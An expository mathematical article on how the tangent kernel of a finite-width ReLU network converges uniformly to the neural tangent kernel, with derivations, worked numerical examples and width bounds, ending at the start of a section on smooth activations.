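# Uniform convergence of a finite-width network's training kernel to the neural tangent kernel

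## The trained network, its tangent kernel and the infinite-width limit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them so that the network's outputs on a set of examples move towards the correct answers, or labels. The outputs depend on the weights in a complicated, non-linear way, so it is hard to predict what function training will produce. But *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that as the layers grow wider, training comes to resemble kernel regression, an older method whose solution has an explicit formula.

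A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. Formally, it is the inner product of a feature vector computed from x and one computed from x′. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input from a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel is the kernel that wide networks lead to.

Real networks have finite width, so the resemblance is only approximate. A finite network's kernel is random at the start of training and changes as the weights change. Uniform convergence means this kernel stays close to the neural tangent kernel for all inputs and all training times at once. Given such a result, one can study how well a wide network does on new data by studying kernel regression.

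### The network and its training

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input $x_i$ (a vector of d numbers) with a label $y_i$ (a single number). Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, work with a fully connected network, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. It has L hidden layers, and m, the width, is the number of neurons in each:

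$$\alpha^{(1)}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\;\sigma(Ax+b),\qquad \alpha^{(l)}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\;\sigma\big(W^{(l-1)}\alpha^{(l-1)}(x)\big)\ \text{ for } l=2,\dots,L,$$

$$g(x)=W^{(L)}\alpha^{(L)}(x)+c.$$

Here σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function, which acts on each entry separately. The parameters are the matrices A and W, the vector b and the number c, and each of their entries starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. (Li and colleagues let the layers differ in width by a constant factor, which changes nothing below.)

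At random initialization, the factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ keeps the expected squared length of each layer's output equal to that of the vector (x, 1). Each layer has m neurons, so without the 1/m the squared length would grow in proportion to m. The 2 compensates for ReLU, which sets half of the values to zero on average.

Write θ for the list of all parameters and f(x; θ) for the output. For now f is just g; a small modification comes later. Training lowers the squared loss

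$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Ordinary gradient descent takes small steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Gradient flow is the same procedure with infinitely small steps, so that the parameters $\theta_t$ follow a differential equation in the training time t:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t).$$

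### From moving weights to a moving function

The step that brings in a kernel is one use of the chain rule. Pick any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, and write $f_t(x)$ for $f(x;\theta_t)$. Its rate of change is the inner product of its parameter gradient with the velocity of the parameters:

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=\Big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t),\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}\Big\rangle=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t),\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)\big\rangle\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

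The inner product in the sum is the empirical tangent kernel,

$$K_t(x,x')=\big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t)\big\rangle .$$

Let X stand for the n training inputs, $K_t(x,X)$ for the row of n kernel values between x and each of them, and y for the vector of labels. Then

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac{1}{n}\,K_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-y\big).$$

This is the kernel equation of motion. The vector $f_t(X)-y$ is the residual. If the output at $x_i$ is too high, it pushes the output at $x$ down with strength $K_t(x,x_i)$, or up if the kernel value is negative.

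Nothing in the derivation is approximate, and the width plays no part in it. What makes the equation hard to use is that $K_t$ depends on $\theta_t$, which itself depends on everything that has happened in training so far. The neural tangent kernel, written $K^{NT}$, removes the dependence. Putting it in place of $K_t$ gives the kernel gradient flow

$$\frac{d}{dt}f^{NTK}_t(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\,K^{NT}(x,X)\,\big(f^{NTK}_t(X)-y\big),$$

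which is a linear equation with constant coefficients. If the output is zero at t = 0, the solution, as Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*, write it, is

$$f^{NTK}_t(x)=K^{NT}(x,X)\,K^{NT}(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K^{NT}(X,X)\,t/n}\big)\,y ,$$

where $K^{NT}(X,X)$ is the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. As t grows, the exponential dies away and what remains is ordinary kernel regression without regularisation.

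A rough count for one hidden layer of m neurons shows why a fixed kernel should be a good approximation. The derivative of the output with respect to a single output weight has size about $1/\sqrt m$. The kernel therefore adds up m products of size about 1/m, which amounts to averaging over m random neurons, and this average approaches a fixed value as m grows. If training moves each output weight by about $1/\sqrt m$ in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by about $m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)\cdot(1/\sqrt m)=1$, which is enough to fit labels of ordinary size. Each weight still hardly moves compared with its starting size of about 1, so the gradients, and hence the kernel, stay nearly the same.

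Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training because the weights move so little that the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The tangent kernel of a model exactly linear in its weights never changes, since the model's gradient does not depend on them. They attribute laziness to the scale of the model's output rather than to width as such. In the network above, the $\sqrt{2/m}$ factors link this scale to the width.

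### The limiting kernel for ReLU

Jacot and colleagues gave the limit as a recursion over layers. For ReLU every step has a closed form, through two functions known as the arc-cosine kernels:

$$\kappa_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_1(u)=\frac{\sqrt{1-u^2}+u\,(\pi-\arccos u)}{\pi}.$$

For two vectors of length 1 with inner product $u$, a neuron with random normal weights is active (has a positive input to its ReLU) for both with probability $\kappa_0(u)/2$. The average product of its two outputs is $\kappa_1(u)/2$. The factor 2 in the network's scaling cancels the $1/2$ in both expressions.

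Write $\tilde x=(x,1)$ for the input with a 1 appended, which takes care of the first-layer bias b, and let $\bar u$ be the cosine of the angle between $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$. Start from $u_0=\bar u$ and apply $\kappa_1$ once per layer, so that $u_{r+1}=\kappa_1(u_r)$. Then

$$K^{NT}(x,x')=1+\|\tilde x\|\,\|\tilde x'\|\sum_{r=0}^{L}u_r\;\kappa_0(u_r)\,\kappa_0(u_{r+1})\cdots\kappa_0(u_{L-1}),$$

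where the last term, r = L, has no $\kappa_0$ factors and is just $u_L$. Each r stands for one weight matrix. The gradient with respect to that matrix is a product of two vectors, the signal arriving from the layers below and the sensitivity of the output to the layers above. The factor $u_r$ compares the arriving signals for the two inputs and the $\kappa_0$ factors compare the sensitivities. The 1 in front comes from the output bias c.

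As a numerical example, we take two hidden layers and the one-dimensional inputs x = 1 and x′ = −1. The extended vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular, so $\bar u=0$, and each has length $\sqrt2$. The sum is easiest to build layer by layer. The running total starts at $\bar u$, and at each new layer we multiply it by $\kappa_0$ and add the new $\kappa_1$ value.

- With no hidden layer the total is 0.
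- After one hidden layer it is $0\cdot\kappa_0(0)+\kappa_1(0)=1/\pi\approx0.318$.
- After two it is $0.318\cdot\kappa_0(0.318)+\kappa_1(0.318)\approx0.318\cdot0.603+0.494\approx0.686$.

Multiplying by $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$ and adding 1 gives $K^{NT}(1,-1)\approx2.371$. For an input paired with itself, $\bar u=1$ and every term of the sum equals 1, so $K^{NT}(1,1)=K^{NT}(-1,-1)=2\cdot3+1=7$.

### The speed of fitting, and a start from zero

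If the only training inputs are 1 and −1, these values give a kernel matrix with 7 on the diagonal and 2.371 off it. Its eigenvalues are 9.371, for the direction in which both outputs move together, and 4.629, for the direction in which they move apart. Under kernel gradient flow, the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. If the labels are 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, the whole residual lies in the slower direction and shrinks like $e^{-2.31t}$, leaving about one per cent at t = 2. The new input x = 0 is equally similar to both training inputs, so the two errors cancel there and the prediction stays at 0.

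The smallest eigenvalue of $K^{NT}(X,X)$, denoted $\lambda_0$, is 4.629 here. It sets the speed of the slowest part of the fit, and the proof of uniform convergence relies heavily on it, because fast fitting leaves the weights little time to move. Li and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever the training inputs are distinct, but it can still be very small. For a single hidden layer and inputs on a bounded interval, Lai and colleagues show that $\lambda_0$ is of the same order as the smallest gap between two training inputs. For n evenly spaced points, $\lambda_0$ is therefore of order 1/n, and the slowest part of the fit takes time of order n².

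The solution above assumed a zero output at t = 0, but a randomly initialised network starts with a random output function of non-negligible size. Jacot and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit, the fully trained network equals the kernel regression predictor plus a random function left over from this initial output. The leftover function is zero at the training inputs and generally non-zero elsewhere.

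Mirrored initialisation gets rid of the leftover. Take two copies $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(2)}$ of the network, give them identical random weights, and let the trained function be

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\big(g^{(1)}(x)-g^{(2)}(x)\big).$$

At the start the two copies cancel, so f is zero everywhere, but its gradient is not. The gradient has opposite signs for the two copies, so training pushes them apart. The factor $\sqrt2/2$ makes the tangent kernel of f the average of the two copies' kernels. Since these coincide at t = 0, $K_0$ is exactly the starting kernel of one ordinary network. This construction simplifies the theory, and *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) compares it with standard random initialisation. The convergence of the starting kernel does not depend on it, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*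 (2026) proves that, for smooth activation functions, $K_0$ also converges uniformly under ordinary Gaussian initialisation.

### What uniform convergence asks for

The quantity to bound is

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \sup_{x,x'\in B_r}\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big| ,$$

where sup is the supremum, in effect the largest value, and $B_r$ is a ball of radius r in the input space. Some restriction to a bounded region is natural, since the kernel itself grows with the lengths of the inputs. The starting weights are random, so any bound can hold only with high probability, say at least 1 − δ.

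Without the suprema, at t = 0 and for two fixed inputs, the question is whether an average over random neurons is close to its expected value. The supremum over t extends this question to training, and it runs over all t ≥ 0 because a bound up to a fixed time T does not cover a network trained until it fits its data completely.

The supremum over inputs makes the convergence uniform, which is stronger than pointwise convergence. Pointwise convergence means that for each fixed pair of inputs, the error is small with probability 1 − δ. The starting weights for which the bound fails may differ from pair to pair. Because there are infinitely many pairs, the bound could fail for at least one pair under every choice of starting weights. Uniform convergence requires a single event of probability 1 − δ on which the error is small for all pairs at once.

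The difference between pointwise and uniform convergence can matter for the error on new data, as an artificial example shows. Let inputs be spread evenly over a circle of circumference 1, and suppose that the prediction of a network of width $m$ agrees with kernel regression everywhere except on a randomly placed arc of length $1/m$, where it is off by $\sqrt m$. Any fixed input falls in the arc with probability $1/m$, so pointwise convergence holds. Yet the mean squared difference over the circle is $m\cdot(1/m)=1$ at every width. Uniform convergence excludes such spikes. Failures that are rare enough relative to their size would also average out, but pointwise convergence alone does not guarantee that they are. Lai and colleagues complain that most earlier work on how wide networks generalise took the step from pointwise convergence to the error on new data for granted.

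For predictions alone, x′ only needs to range over the n training inputs, because the equation of motion contains no other kernel values. Lai et al. and Li et al. prove the stronger version, in which neither input is restricted to the training set.

The proof splits the error at the starting kernel:

$$\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big|\ \le\ \big|K_0(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big|+\big|K_t(x,x')-K_0(x,x')\big| .$$

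Before training, $K_0$ differs from $K^{NT}$ because the starting weights are random. The kernel drift, $K_t - K_0$, depends on how far training moves the weights.

An experiment by Jacot and colleagues shows both errors. They fixed one point on the unit circle and plotted the kernel between it and every other point on the circle, using ReLU networks with three hidden layers and ten random initializations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. The ten curves varied less at the larger width. The kernel grew over 200 steps of gradient descent, an effect they call inflation, but it grew much less at width 10,000, where it stayed almost fixed.

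They also tested the equation of motion on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They chose labels for which the infinite-width theory predicts that the output moves to its target along a straight line in function space, at a known exponential rate. Among widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider networks kept closer to the line. The narrower ones reached the target sooner, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to inflation of the kernel, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by the same constant.

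### From the limit to uniform bounds

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that $K_0$ converges to a non-random kernel and that $K_t$ stays at that limit, uniformly over a fixed time interval [0, T]. The result about training requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative. This excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero, although they used ReLU in their own experiments and thought the smoothness assumption was probably unnecessary. The theorems also give no estimate of how wide a network has to be.

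A further limitation of the 2018 argument, noted by Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, is that it takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, whereas in a real network they are all finite at the same time. Their own theorems cover ReLU and hold once the narrowest layer is wide enough. They bound the error of the kernel at initialization for a fixed pair of inputs, and they show that the fully trained network agrees with kernel regression at any given test point. These results are pointwise, like most finite-width results of that period.

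In 2023, Lai and colleagues proved uniform convergence of both the kernel and the predictor for networks with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues extended the result in 2024 to any fixed number of hidden layers, with an error that shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/12}$. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) describes rigorous finite-width error bounds for networks partway through training as scarce. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), which studies problems where one least-squares fit is nested inside another, uses the theorem of Li and colleagues as the key step in approximating the network by kernel dynamics throughout training.

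## How close the kernel is at the random start, for fixed inputs

Before training, $K_0$ differs from $K^{NT}$ only because a finite network contains a finite sample of random neurons. With one hidden layer the size of this error is easy to work out. Let $a_j$ be the first-layer weights of neuron j, with its bias as the last entry, and $w_j$ its output weight. Differentiating the output with respect to every parameter gives

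$$K_0(x,x')=1+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m 2\Big[\sigma(a_j\!\cdot\!\tilde x)\,\sigma(a_j\!\cdot\!\tilde x')+w_j^2\,\mathbf 1_j(x,x')\;\tilde x\!\cdot\!\tilde x'\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1_j(x,x')$ is 1 if neuron j is active for both inputs and 0 otherwise. The first product comes from the output weights and the second from the first-layer weights. The neurons are independent and identically distributed, so this is an average of m independent terms. Its expected value is exactly $K^{NT}$, and its typical error is the standard deviation of one term divided by $\sqrt m$.

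For the earlier inputs 1 and −1, now with a single hidden layer, $K^{NT}(1,-1)=1+2/\pi\approx1.637$. The extended inputs are perpendicular, so the second product vanishes, and a single term has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4-4/\pi^2}\approx1.90$. The kernel value is therefore typically off by 0.19 at width 100 and by 0.019 at width 10,000. A width of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\delta)$ is enough for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, and this width grows only logarithmically as the failure probability δ shrinks.

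### How errors pass from layer to layer

In a deeper network, the neurons in the second hidden layer all take input from the same random first layer, so $K_0$ is no longer an average of m independent terms. Arora and colleagues handle this dependence one layer at a time, treating the forward signals separately from the backward sensitivities.

For the signals, once everything below layer l is fixed, the neurons of layer l are independent of each other, and the inner product of the layer's outputs for x and x′ is again an average over m neurons. This average is close to $\kappa_1$ of the actual cosine in the layer below, which already differs slightly from its limit. Each layer therefore carries forward the error from the layer below and adds a new one of order $1/\sqrt m$. The slope of $\kappa_1$ is $\kappa_0$, which is at most 1, so a layer does not enlarge the error in the cosine from the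 layer below. A width of order $L^2\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(L/\delta)$ keeps the inner products in all layers within ε of their limits, so the error up to this point still shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt m$.

The rate is worse for the sensitivities. They depend on the fraction of neurons in each layer that are active for both inputs, and in the limit twice this fraction is $\kappa_0$ of the cosine. The function $\kappa_0$ is infinitely steep at 1. If the true cosine is 1 and the finite network's is 0.99, $\kappa_0$ falls by 0.045. If the finite network's is 0.9999, a hundred times closer, $\kappa_0$ still falls by 0.0045, only ten times less. To get $\kappa_0$ right to within ε, the signals therefore have to be right to within about ε², which by the previous paragraph takes a width of order $(\varepsilon^2)^{-2}=\varepsilon^{-4}$.

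The sensitivities pass back through the same weight matrices that produced the signals, so they are not independent of which neurons are active. However, the signals for two inputs depend only on what each matrix does to two vectors. In directions orthogonal to those vectors, the matrix is still a fresh normal draw, and Arora and colleagues show that replacing it with an independent copy adds only another error of order $1/\sqrt m$.

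Adding up the errors over the layers gives their Theorem 3.1. Fix two inputs of length at most 1. If every hidden layer has at least

$$m\;\ge\;C\,\frac{L^6}{\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{L}{\delta}$$

neurons, for some constant C, then $|K_0(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')|\le(L+1)\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1 − δ. The sixth power of L arises because the errors in the sensitivities add up over L layers. Each layer then has to be accurate to about ε/L, which turns a requirement of $L^2/\varepsilon^4$ into $L^6/\varepsilon^4$. With the depth fixed, what remains is a width of order $\varepsilon^{-4}\ln(1/\delta)$ for an error of order ε.

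### What the fourth power costs

Li and colleagues put $\varepsilon=m^{-1/5}$ into this bound. The width condition $m\ge C_1\varepsilon^{-4}\ln(C_2/\delta)$ then becomes $m^{1/5}\ge C_1\ln(C_2/\delta)$, which holds for every sufficiently wide network. So the kernel error at a fixed pair is of order $m^{-1/5}$ times the square of the largest input length. The bound also permits an exponent of 1/4, up to a logarithmic factor, but the slightly worse exponent allows a failure probability as small as roughly $e^{-c\,m^{1/5}}$ for some constant $c$, which is useful when the bound has to hold for very many pairs at once.

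This bound is larger than $1/\sqrt m$ by a factor of $m^{3/10}$. Ignoring constants, it is 0.16 instead of 0.01 at width 10,000, and reaching 0.01 takes ten billion neurons instead of ten thousand. This does not weaken the final theorem of Li and colleagues, because the kernel drift contributes a larger error there, of order $m^{-1/12}$ up to a logarithm.

The fourth power probably reflects the proof more than the networks. The slope of $\kappa_0$ is infinite only for inputs in the same or exactly opposite directions. For any other fixed pair the slope is finite, and the same steps would give an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, with a constant that depends on the angle. Arora and colleagues use the worst case so that one width is enough whichever pair is fixed.

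Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* proves an error of order $\sqrt{d/m}\,\ln m$ for deep networks whose activation function is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, such as tanh. This matches the one-layer rate up to a logarithmic factor, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. For deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound whose slowest-decaying term is $\sqrt L\,m^{-1/6}$. Both bounds hold for all inputs at once, which is stronger than a fixed pair requires.

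All these rates are for fixed depth and growing width. Hanin and Nica (2019) prove in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the starting kernel of a ReLU network does not become deterministic if depth grows in proportion to width.

Related papers measure how close the network's starting output, rather than its kernel, is to its limit. As the width grows, the output of a random network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Celli's *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds the distance between the output's distribution at a single input and its Gaussian limit by order $1/\sqrt m$, even if the weights are not normally distributed. The same rate holds for several inputs under extra conditions on the activation function and the limiting covariance, and the depth may grow like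 $(\log m)^{1/3}$. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) gives explicit bounds for architectures built from a general set of elementary operations, and *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) extends the approximation from finitely many inputs to whole functions. The proof of uniform convergence does not need these results, because mirrored initialisation makes the starting output zero.

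### From one pair to the whole kernel matrix

Training uses the kernel values between all n training inputs together. Write r for the residual. On the training inputs, the equation of motion gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2=-\frac2n\,r^{\top}K_t(X,X)\,r\;\le\;-\frac2n\,\lambda_{\min}\big(K_t(X,X)\big)\,\|r\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. As long as this eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the residual shrinks exponentially. Without such a lower bound, there would be no good limit on how far the weights travel. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* has to deal with this case, because it averages over all random starts, including the rare ones with no lower bound on the eigenvalue. Those starts contribute a term that grows with training time like $t^8$, though it shrinks quickly with width.

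The eigenvalue that theory controls is $\lambda_0$, which belongs to $K^{NT}$. It carries over to the finite network through the inequality

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(K_0(X,X)\big)\;\ge\;\lambda_0-\big\|K_0(X,X)-K^{NT}(X,X)\big\|_{op},$$

where the operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{op}$ of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If the norm of the difference is at most $\lambda_0/2$, the finite network starts with a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_0/2$.

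One way to bound the difference between the kernel matrix and its limit is entry by entry. If every entry is within ε of its limit, the operator norm of the difference is at most nε, so ε = λ0/(2n) keeps it within λ0/2. Dividing the failure probability among the pairs of inputs increases the width by only a factor of order ln n. But with the bound of Arora and colleagues, an ε this small means a width of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$ at fixed depth.

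For one hidden layer it is possible to treat the matrix as a whole, since $K_0(X,X)$ is then an average of independent random matrices, one per neuron. The standard tool is the matrix Bernstein inequality. Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be independent symmetric n × n random matrices with mean zero, and suppose that $\|X_i\|_{op}\le M$ for each i and that $\big\|\sum_i\mathbb E X_i^2\big\|_{op}\le v$. Then for every s > 0,

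$$\mathbb P\Big(\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^kX_i\Big\|_{op}\ge s\Big)\;\le\;2n\,\exp\Big(-\frac{s^2}{2v+2Ms/3}\Big).$$

Here v acts as a variance. For small deviations s, it dominates the denominator, and the bound falls off like the tail of a normal distribution. The term with M allows for single matrices that are unusually large. The matrix size appears explicitly only in the factor 2n, so it adds only ln(2n) to the required exponent. It can also enter through v and M, which matters a great deal.

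### A worked example with tanh

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, applies the inequality to a network with one hidden layer and tanh as its activation function, as part of a convergence proof written in the proof-checking language Lean. (ReLU neurons with normal weights would not do here, because their matrices have no fixed bound M.) Zhu uses mirrored initialisation, so the m neurons come in m/2 pairs with equal hidden weights and with output weights +1 and −1. The two neurons of a pair contribute the same matrix to the kernel, and $K_0(X,X)$ is therefore an average of only k = m/2 independent matrices $A_i$, with entries

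$$(A_i)_{ab}=\tanh(z_a)\tanh(z_b)+\tanh'(z_a)\tanh'(z_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle ,$$

where $z_a$ is the value that enters the tanh of pair i at training input $x_a$.

Take n = 16 inputs of length 1 in dimension 8, a deviation of s = 0.3 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. The diagonal entries of $A_i$ are at most 2, so its norm is at most 2n = 32. Let V be a bound on the norm of $\mathbb E A_i^2$, the variance per pair before averaging. Zhu's version of the inequality has 4n in place of 2n in front of the exponential, and solving it for the number of pairs gives

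$$k=\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)\,\big(2V+\tfrac43ns\big)}{s^2}=\frac{8.764\,(2V+6.4)}{0.09}.$$

The standard choice for V is the square of the largest possible norm, 32² = 1,024. This gives k ≈ 200,000 pairs, or about 400,000 neurons. The sharper choice is the norm of $\mathbb E A_i^2$. Its median over ten random draws of the inputs is 19.7, which gives about 4,450 pairs, or 8,900 neurons.

The gap is large because the standard variance bound treats every neuron's matrix as if it had the largest possible norm and stretched the same direction as all the others. With that bound, the matrix inequality is hardly better than bounding each entry separately with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each term in an average and requires about 465,000 neurons if each entry is assumed to lie between −2 and 2. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the tighter variance bound. This refinement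 is classical. Zhu noticed that the standard bound was loose because the Lean version of the inequality takes the variance bound as an explicit input.

| Neurons required (δ = 0.01) | 16 inputs, dimension 8 | 32 inputs, dimension 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation 0.3, standard variance bound | 400,108 | 1,724,321 |
| Deviation 0.3, sharper bound (median) | 8,903 | 16,797 |
| Deviation λ0/2, standard variance bound | 33 to 61 million | 85 to 210 million |
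| Deviation λ0/2, sharper bound | 0.55 to 1.4 million | 0.59 to 1.9 million |

Only the last two rows matter for training. Zhu puts $\lambda_0$ between 0.048 and 0.066 for the 16 training inputs. A deviation of 0.3 is several times larger than that, so it doesn't rule out an eigenvalue of zero for $K_0(X,X)$. Reducing the deviation to $\lambda_0/2$ raises even the sharper requirement to around a million neurons.

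The widths are numerical estimates. Lean checks the inequality, but the sharper variance comes from a simulation with 400,000 random neurons for each draw of the inputs, and $\lambda_0$ comes from numerical integration. The widths also concern only how close the kernel matrix is at the random start. Zhu's theorem about the whole of training needs far wider networks.

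## How much the kernel changes when the weights move a little

The kernel drift depends on how far training moves the weights and on how quickly the kernel changes as they move. The second question needs no knowledge of training. Suppose only that every weight matrix stays within a distance τ of its starting value,

$$\|W_t-W_0\|_F\le\tau ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (Why training keeps the weights this close is a separate part of the proof.) A hidden weight matrix has m² entries of size about 1, so its own Frobenius norm is about m. At width 10,000, τ = 1 therefore means that a typical weight in such a matrix changes by only 0.0001.

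The kernel is an inner product of gradients, so its change splits into two terms:

$$K_t(x,x')-K_0(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla f_t(x),\,\nabla f_t(x')-\nabla f_0(x')\big\rangle+\big\langle\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_0(x),\,\nabla f_0(x')\big\rangle .$$

For bounded inputs, the gradients have length of order 1 at every width, so the kernel's drift is at most of the same order as the change in the gradient.

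### ReLU networks: counting the neurons that switch

The gradient with respect to a weight matrix has two factors, and one of them, the signal from the layer below, hardly changes. A random starting matrix turns a vector of length 1 into one of length about $\sqrt m$, and moving the matrix by τ adds a vector of length at most τ. The relative change is therefore at most about $\tau/\sqrt m$, and Li and colleagues prove that it stays of this order through all the layers.

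The sensitivities are harder to control. A ReLU neuron passes sensitivity back unchanged when it is active and blocks it otherwise. If its input moves from −0.001 to 0.001, its output barely changes, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. We therefore need to bound how many neurons can switch on or off.

At the start, the inputs to the m neurons of a layer are, after rescaling, independent standard normal numbers. Moving that layer's weights by τ changes the vector of these inputs by a length of at most τ. The way to switch as many neurons as possible is to spend this whole budget on the ones nearest zero. Among m standard normal numbers, the k-th nearest to zero lies at a distance of about k/m, so switching the nearest k takes a total squared change of about $k\cdot(k/m)^2$. Setting this equal to τ² gives

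$$k^3\approx m^2\tau^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\approx m^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}.$$

With the constants of the normal distribution included, k is about $1.24\,(m\tau)^{2/3}$. For τ = 1, that is 576 neurons out of 10,000, or 12,400 out of a million, so the share that can switch falls slowly with width.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) makes this argument rigorous using a threshold ξ. At most about ξm neurons start with an input within ξ of zero, and the proof counts all of them as switching. Any other neuron switches only if its input changes by more than ξ, and a total squared change of τ² allows at most τ²/ξ² such neurons. The sum $\xi m+\tau^2/\xi^2$ is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the two terms are equal. This happens at $\xi=(\tau^2/m)^{1/3}$, where each term is $m^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}$.

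This argument covers every movement of length τ at once, because its only random quantity is the number of neurons that start near zero. That matters because the path training takes depends on the starting weights. The bound fails with probability at most about $e^{-c\,m^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}}$ for some constant c.

It remains to turn switched neurons into a change in the gradient. In the last hidden layer, the sensitivity of the output to an active neuron is $\sqrt{2/m}$ times its output weight. If s neurons switch and their output weights are of ordinary size, the vector of sensitivities changes by a length of about $\sqrt{s/m}$. The switched neurons might happen to have unusually large output weights. To allow for this, the proof takes a union bound over all the sets of s neurons, of which there are up to $m^s$, and this costs a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$. With $s=m^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}$ the change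 is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\ln m}{m}}=m^{-1/6}\,\tau^{1/3}\sqrt{\ln m}.$$

This is larger than the change in the signals, so it determines the size of the gradient's change and of the drift. Li and colleagues prove the bound for the gradient with respect to every layer's weights, with constants that depend on the depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that their bound on the number of switching neurons grows in proportion to the depth $L$, and their bound on the change in the signals grows like $L^{5/2}$. However, they train only the hidden layers and keep the inputs on a sphere, while Li and colleagues train every layer and also let the input shift slightly, treating this shift as another small change to the first weight matrix.

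### Where the exponent 1/12 comes from

Li and colleagues set τ to order $m^{1/4}$. The exponent of m in the drift is then $-\tfrac16+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac1{12}$. In full, their Proposition 34 fixes two inputs z and z′ and assumes that every weight matrix stays within order $m^{1/4}$ of its start. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-c\,m^{5/6}}$,

$$\sup_t\big|K_t(x,x')-K_0(z,z')\big|\;\le\;C\,m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$$

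for all x within a distance of order 1/m of z and all x′ equally close to z′. The constant C grows with the square of the largest input length. The extension from fixed inputs to all inputs will need both the room around z and z′ and the very small failure probability.

The distance the weights must move during training depends on the number of examples, the labels and $\lambda_0$, but it does not grow with width, so $\tau=m^{1/4}$ exceeds it once the network is wide enough. The data therefore affect only how wide the network must be, not the constant $C$. If $\tau$ were a fixed distance $D$, the drift would be of order $D^{1/3}m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}$. This is a better rate, but its constant depends on the data set.

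Ignoring constants, the bound is $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$, which rises until the width $m$ reaches about 400 and is still 1.4 at width 10,000. It falls to 0.1 at about $10^{22}$ neurons per layer, whereas $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}$ falls to 0.1 at about $10^{10}$.

Some of the looseness in the bound comes from the first step, which bounds the inner products. For one hidden layer, the kernel is an average over neurons, and switching a neuron only adds or removes its own term. Switching s of the m neurons therefore changes the kernel by about s/m, up to a logarithm. The general argument gives $\sqrt{s/m}$ because it allows for a change in the gradient that points along the whole gradient, although the change is confined to the s switched neurons. For 576 switched neurons out of 10,000, s/m is about 0.06 and $\sqrt{s/m}$ is 0.24. For τ = 1, using s/m improves the rate from $m^{-1/6}$ to $m^{-1/3}$.

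### Smooth activation functions: the second derivative

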